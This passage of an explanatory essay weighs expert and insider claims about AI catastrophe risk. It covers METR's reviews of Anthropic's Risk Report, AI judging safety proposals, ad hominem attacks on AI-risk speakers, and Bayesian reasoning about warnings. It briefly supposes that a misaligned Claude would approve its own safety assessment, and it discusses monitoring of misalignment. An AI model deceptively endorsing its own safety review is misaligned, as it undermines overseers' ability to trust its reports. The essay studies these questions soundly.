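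Experts also disagree less than the labels "tool" and "agent" imply. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views by thinking that 10% is far too high an estimate but that a 1% risk would be well worth working on.

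### Evidence that companies keep private

A reviewer with the right skills can still reach the wrong conclusion if evidence is missing. AI companies know far more about their newest models than they publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. The argument rests on eight main claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

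*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October assessment of that argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes material omitted from the public version, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

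Their best guess was that the risk, as of July 2026, was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because their conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited abilities, it will be less reassuring with each more capable model.

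Examples withheld from the public version changed METR's view of one premise, leading Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader of the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have found the mistake by checking the reasoning.

A reviewer with access can also find ordinary errors. For its February report, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have recorded 16 answers of "unlikely", which would have looked reassuring. Five people initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up only with them.

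Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of people using the model without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

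METR got much wider access for its study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers, but did not try the models itself. The public *Risk Report* said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording is accurate for 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

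METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Other people can't fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

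Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons to give several unconnected groups the same access. They don't show that METR misread the staff survey, where its criticism went against the company.

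### Whether AI can do the checking

Computers can check some reasoning better than people can. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. AI systems can now write long proofs in this form. For a theorem about power-seeking, or the algebra in Thorstad's argument about high risk, a machine-checked proof would show that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

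A proof assistant would have been less help with the missing subtraction in the *AI 2027* model. The program correctly computed a curve, but not the one the forecasters intended. A proof assistant could have caught the error only if it had been given a precise statement of the intended curve to compare with the code. No proof could have justified the choice of a 10% reduction in each doubling time.

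AI agents also do well on safety research when a test can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced these failures significantly.

Most premises about catastrophe have no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a closer equivalent, the ability to judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

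At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, another agreed 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. The final test uses only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, on which other researchers would agree with the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time.

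The best of the 19 AI models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the preferred answer 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Luck may explain much of the 60%. On 92 pairs, a model whose preferences had nothing to do with the researchers' would typically score within about five points of 50%. Among 19 such models, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, almost exactly the observed range. Fable 5 shows some sign of real ability, because its score rose by 12 points in each of two versions of the test when it did more reasoning.

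Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so anyone who asks an AI system to compare two arguments should ask again with the order reversed. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

The human score measures only how much ten people agree on cases chosen for being clear. It doesn't measure whether the research they preferred would succeed, so a model could disagree with them and be right. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) present three more benchmarks, which cover the kind of argument used in philosophy and in speculation about AI's future, where experiments rarely show who is right. Many of Carlsmith's premises depend on such arguments.

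Anthropic's August *Risk Report* includes a section in which its model Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment. If Claude points out a contradiction between two passages, a person can check it by reading them. Claude's approval is much weaker evidence, because the assessment is about whether models like Claude are misaligned, and a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

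## Critiques of the author and critiques of the argument

The suspicion that a misaligned Claude would approve its own safety assessment concerns the reviewer. It is a good reason to discount the approval, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the assessment. People who argue about AI catastrophe often raise such suspicions about one another, and they raised many in September 2026, after the resignation that prompted Hubinger's figure.

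### Coxon's warning and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said executives tone down their fears in the press. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put his audience at 100 million within two days.

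Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% in a reply that said Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Hubinger admitted Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei, the company's chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

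Some critics objected to what the posts left out. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had produced no emails or specific incidents, named no project that someone could shut down, and proposed no law. She quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle because he revealed no private information about either company. These objections would apply no matter who had written the posts. The Daily Wire (2026) instead criticized Coxon himself, calling him "this random guy" whom television stations were presenting as an expert.

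### What Coxon was in a position to know

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, defended Coxon against the personal attacks but rejected his conclusion. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) describes false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and a thread that portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Someone else had called him an entry-level employee, though he had already spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Gizmodo reported that he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. A critic could therefore truthfully say that he was at Anthropic for only months, but leaving out his years at OpenAI would be misleading.

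Marcus separated two of Coxon's claims. The first was that people at these companies fear their own technology. Coxon had worked beside them for three years, so he was a good witness to that, and Hubinger soon confirmed it. The second was that AI might kill everyone within a few years. Whether that is true depends on how wars, governments and infrastructure work as well as on how models are trained, and Marcus saw little reason to think that AI researchers know much about the first three.

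Marcus also objected to the argument itself. Even if a superintelligent system wanted to take over, he said, someone would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human, and he had never seen a sophisticated explanation. Vermeer and Kaveh pointed out the same gap, which would exist however much experience Coxon had.

Two other parts of the post are weaker. Coxon had not set out his reasoning, so Marcus assumed it resembled the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and criticised that argument instead. If he assumed wrongly, his criticism does not apply to Coxon. Marcus also argued that a decade of such warnings has made AI companies richer, because investors respond to each one with more money. That would be a reason to warn people differently, but it would not show that the warnings are false.

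### Gold's post, claim by claim

Gold's complaint about Hubinger's figure contains remarks about the speakers, about the evidence, and about how people should behave in public:

| Remark | Subject | What it could show if true |
|---|---|---|
| The people who say this are often young programmers with narrow expertise | Speakers | Readers should defer to them less |
| Hubinger left college in 2019, and neither he nor Coxon has ten years' professional experience | Speakers | The same |
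| Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI | Evidence | The figure can't come from counting cases |
| No established field has a record of predicting one | Evidence | Nobody's forecast deserves automatic trust |
| The probabilities come from judgement, not data or a model | Evidence | A reader has nothing to re-derive |
| Publishing such a number is "wildly irresponsible" | Conduct | Hubinger should have warned people without it |

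A simple way to sort such remarks is to imagine that someone else made the same claim. Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, has also given a figure for the risk of extinction. Gold's remarks about youth and graduation dates don't apply to Hinton, so only the remarks about missing data and models, which still apply in full, count against the number.

The remarks about careers still have a legitimate use. Gold argues that journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from Anthropic's "alignment science lead" and assume it is an expert estimate. If readers believe the figure because of the job title, it is fair to ask what the job qualifies Hubinger to judge. His job covers alignment, and Gold would want experience of biology, infrastructure and government as well. Citing his graduation date is a poor substitute for this point, because the date doesn't show what he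 has learned in the seven years since.

The remark about conduct needs a separate argument, because whether a number is well founded doesn't determine whether posting it does harm. Even a well-founded number could do harm when someone posts it without explanation to millions of people.

### Four kinds of ad hominem argument

An ad hominem argument rejects a claim by citing facts about the person who makes it. Logic textbooks often list it as a fallacy, but it is one only when those facts have no bearing on whether to believe the claim. The September quarrel supplied examples of four common kinds:

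- **Character:** Coxon is a political operative, so people should ignore him.
- **Credentials:** he is a random guy, or too young.
- **Motive:** AI companies issue these warnings to sell their products.
- **Inconsistency:** Anthropic's leaders can't believe what they say, because they keep building.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the last two as what critics hear when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI. Inconsistent behaviour is some evidence about sincerity, since most people who believed that a machine might kill their families would stop building it. But someone might sincerely believe this and continue because they expect less careful rivals to build the machine anyway. Inconsistency also can't settle whether the warning is true. Coxon resigned over the warning and Amodei stayed, but they made much the same warning,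 and its truth doesn't depend on what either of them chose to do.

Attacks on credentials are easy to confuse with fair questions about authority. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* reviews experiments in which people read short dialogues containing personal attacks and rated how reasonable each reply was on a seven-point scale. They rated an attack as less unreasonable when it looked like a challenge to the other speaker's authority, even if that speaker had never appealed to any. Hubinger's post is a borderline case because he wrote "I personally think", but newspapers reported his view mainly because of his job.

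### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most people can't check an argument about how training shapes a network's goals, so they have to decide whom to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied this problem in its simplest form, where a novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

1. The arguments the experts give. A novice may be unable to judge the premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only be the result of practice in debating.
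2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Credentials, which are other experts' assessments of someone's competence.
4. Interests and biases.
5. Track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all. A novice today can't predict an eclipse in 2130, but anyone standing in the right place on the day can see whether the astronomer was right.

Facts about a person are therefore relevant, and they make up three of the five kinds of evidence. The best of the five, a track record, is unavailable for Hubinger's figure because nobody has one for predicting extinctions.

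Goldman illustrates the fourth kind with a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations. Suppose that 38 in every 100 drugs deserve an unfavourable report, but companies publish only five of those reports and describe the other 95 drugs favourably. A favourable report from a company then raises the chance that the drug is good only from 62% to 65% (62 out of 95). An unfavourable one is almost conclusive, because the company had an incentive not to publish it. The real gap may have a more innocent explanation, if companies sponsor studies of more promising drugs.

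*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople who try to choose between conflicting experts won't reliably reach a better justified opinion. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that expert judgements made under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. Mizrahi's claim is too pessimistic for near-term questions about AI, since experts far outscored the public on the resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, but it may be right for questions about extinction.

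### How far a warning should move a reader

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out how much weight a person's opinion deserves. Applied to a warning, the rule is

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the risk is high) / P(warning if the risk is low).

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% credence that the risk from AI is high, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a warning. The effect depends on how likely the speaker was to give it in each case (all the numbers are invented):

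| Chance of a warning if the risk is high | Chance of a warning if the risk is low | Odds multiplied by | Reader's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

A warning from the speaker in the top row triples the odds. The speaker in the bottom row would almost certainly warn people whatever the facts, so their warning doesn't change the odds. The middle row is for a reader who thinks the speaker is equally likely to be either of these two.

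Suppose a reader who puts the risk at 10% trusts a speaker's warning and moves to 25%, then learns that the speaker would have given the same warning whatever the risk was. The reader should go back to 10%, but no lower, because the speaker's unreliability is not evidence that the risk is low. People treat it as such evidence when they move from "Coxon has no expertise" or "Anthropic wants publicity" to "AI is safe". Discrediting a source returns readers to what they would have believed without it, and some readers would already have believed the risk was high.

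An unreliable speaker's silence is as uninformative as their warnings. If the speaker in the top row says nothing, the odds fall to a seventh of their previous value (10% divided by 70%), and the reader's credence falls from 10% to 1.6%. If the speaker in the bottom row says nothing, the reader's credence stays at 10%. So if a critic shows that AI companies would warn people whether or not the risk is real, an end to the warnings shouldn't make anyone feel safer.

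The same calculation applies to a second warning. If another speaker is as reliable as the one in the top row and reached the view independently, the two warnings together raise the reader's credence from 10% to 50%. But if the second speaker is a colleague who would echo the first 80% of the time whether the risk is high or low, the second warning adds nothing, and the reader should stay at 25%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and notes that a guru and his followers together provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

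Hubinger and Coxon were colleagues with much of the same information, so their agreement about the danger is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view independently. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company's more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Perhaps they have seen evidence that others haven't, or perhaps the people who joined early and have since become senior were already the most worried about AI. Only the first explanation would make their opinions informative. Agreement among sceptics is also weaker evidence if they learned their scepticism from one another.

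### When the reasoning is public

A speaker's identity and motives matter much less once the speaker has published the reasoning and other people have checked it. Carlsmith's six inputs multiply to 5.14% regardless of his age, employer or motives. Readers of titotal's audit didn't need to know who had written it, because they could look at the code.

Facts about the author are still relevant to the parts of an argument that nobody can check. Carlsmith's 40% estimate for alignment difficulty, for example, is a judgement, even though his reasons for it are public. An author may also leave out contrary evidence, and is more likely to do so if they have something to gain. A reader who suspects this should look for omissions before deciding whether to reject the result.

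Insiders deserve extra weight mainly when they have private evidence. Axios points out that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data months before, so their staff may be warning about progress that nobody outside can observe. Coxon might have seen such evidence, but he disclosed none, so readers had to depend more on his reliability than if he had described what he saw.

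### An experiment on attacking scientists

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on which attacks work, run first on 439 American college students and then on 199 adults from 39 states. Each participant read 24 scientific claims, 12 of them fillers to disguise the purpose of the study. Of the other 12, six appeared alone and six each came with a different type of attack. The topics were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have firm opinions.

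In one example, a Dr. Martinez finds that a chemical in foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Participants might then read that his study had no control group, that he had made up data, or that he had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years. They rated their attitude to the truth of the claim, not to the scientist, on a six-point scale. The table shows how far each attack moved the average rating away from that of the same claim without an attack:

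| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist made up data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist made up data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist has a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

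The first four attacks had moderate effects that did not differ reliably from one another. The last two, which questioned the researchers' competence, had no reliable effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected a flaw in the study to have a larger effect than a conflict of interest, but suggesting that a researcher was paid by a company worked as well as finding a real problem with the research. If the result carries over to AI, the charge that companies are selling something should persuade more people than Gold's remarks about graduation dates.

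The participants may have been reasonable. They couldn't check the foot powder research, so they relied on testimony, and a paid consultant's testimony is weaker evidence. The experiment also can't show whether they went too far and took the scientist's loss of credibility as evidence that the claim was false. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group to rate each claim without any scientist behind it. If ratings after an attack were lower than that group's, people would be making that mistake.

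### Hype, regulation and ideology

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three motives that cynics attribute to AI companies. Talk of extinction might advertise how powerful the product is, distract people from present harms such as plagiarism, or persuade governments to let only a few large companies build AI. Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons:

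- Experts outside the companies are just as worried. More than half of the AI researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.
- The leaders who give these warnings held the same views before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, in a conversation whose transcript fills 62 pages, when he had no job in the technology industry.
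- As corporate plots, these would be incredibly dumb.

The second reason is the best evidence, because an interest that Amodei acquired years later can't explain what he said in 2013. That interest could still affect how often he repeats the warning or which remedies he prefers. The first reason shows that many people without a company to promote share the worry, though Alexander doesn't directly compare rates inside and outside the companies. Alexander also says that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but the same paragraph describes him leaving Google. This error hardly matters, because Hinton's warnings came as he left.

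Coxon's resignation provides similar evidence. He gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was due to go public. Forlini counted this in his favour because nobody could accuse him of profiting from what he condemned.

Sincerity is only part of reliability, however. In the example above, the most trustworthy speaker had a 30% chance of warning people even if the risk was low. Suppose that 10 of those 30 percentage points came from deliberate exaggeration and 20 from honest mistakes. If the speaker gives up a fortune and this rules out exaggeration, the warning multiplies the odds by 4.5 instead of 3, and the reader's estimate rises to 33% instead of 25%. Only expertise or a good argument, not a lost fortune or a transcript from 2013, can reduce the 20 points that come from honest mistakes.

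The drug companies in Goldman's example had an obvious interest in favourable results, so readers knew which way to correct for it. AI companies could gain or lose from fear of AI, which might attract investors or favourable regulation but might also bring lawsuits, strict laws and boycotts. A reader who doesn't know which effect is larger can't tell whether the companies' estimates are too high or too low.

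Other critics suspect an ideology. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport, a computer scientist, guesses that AI companies build risky agents because their leaders see themselves as prophets of a digital god, but admits to being uncertain about this. Newport also makes a separate technical argument that the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision, and that companies could stop developing them with almost no loss of revenue. Newport also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Engineers and accountants could test these claims, and the results wouldn't depend on whether Amodei's beliefs resemble a religion.

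People make motive arguments against the sceptics as well. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI in order to avoid regulation. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried, but Alexander notes that he runs a $3 billion AI company. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's opinion because he has money at stake should dismiss LeCun's too, and dismissing both adds no information about AI.

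### The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander both say they care about the difference between criticizing a person and criticizing an argument, and each has accused the other of ignoring it. On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, saying that Pinker had done enough calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous". He also accused Pinker of making or promoting claims that people fear AI only because they are male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy.

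In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and denied having called him names. Pinker still considered most of the scenarios preposterous, but insisted that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He is right, and it is fair to call a scenario "preposterous" if the critic gives reasons. But Pinker had not always kept the two kinds of attack separate. In remarks published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he criticised chains of reasoning that add "one dubious assumption after another", which is an objection to the argument. He also said that people who worry about AI share bad habits of thought, "not to mention membership", with the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Shared membership is relevant to whether they reached their views independently, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

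Pinker refused the debate because he said debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience, and he suggested betting on verifiable predictions instead. Goldman's warning about polished debaters supports him. Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but he wanted one anyway because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable" and would have enjoyed watching Pinker squirm. In his reply, Alexander promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards, which at least lets readers separate the critique of the argument from the critique of the author.

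Alexander's response to Pinker mixes critiques of the argument with critiques of the author. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising to omniscience. He held that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander cited Pinker's failed predictions about language models, which are relevant as a track record, but then called him stubborn, which adds nothing to that record.

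Alexander answered the argument itself by saying that abilities tend to rise together. Studies of rats, primates and birds have found a general factor behind different mental skills, and AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence is only a collection of separate skills. It doesn't answer Pinker's other point, because a system with every mental skill might still have to wait for experimental results.

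By November the personal part of the quarrel had become entertainment. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) awarded points to each side in the novelist's voice and took half a point off Pinker for the length of his latest reply. Robbins also noted that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. They disagree about what kind of machine it is, and facts about either man's honour can't settle that disagreement.
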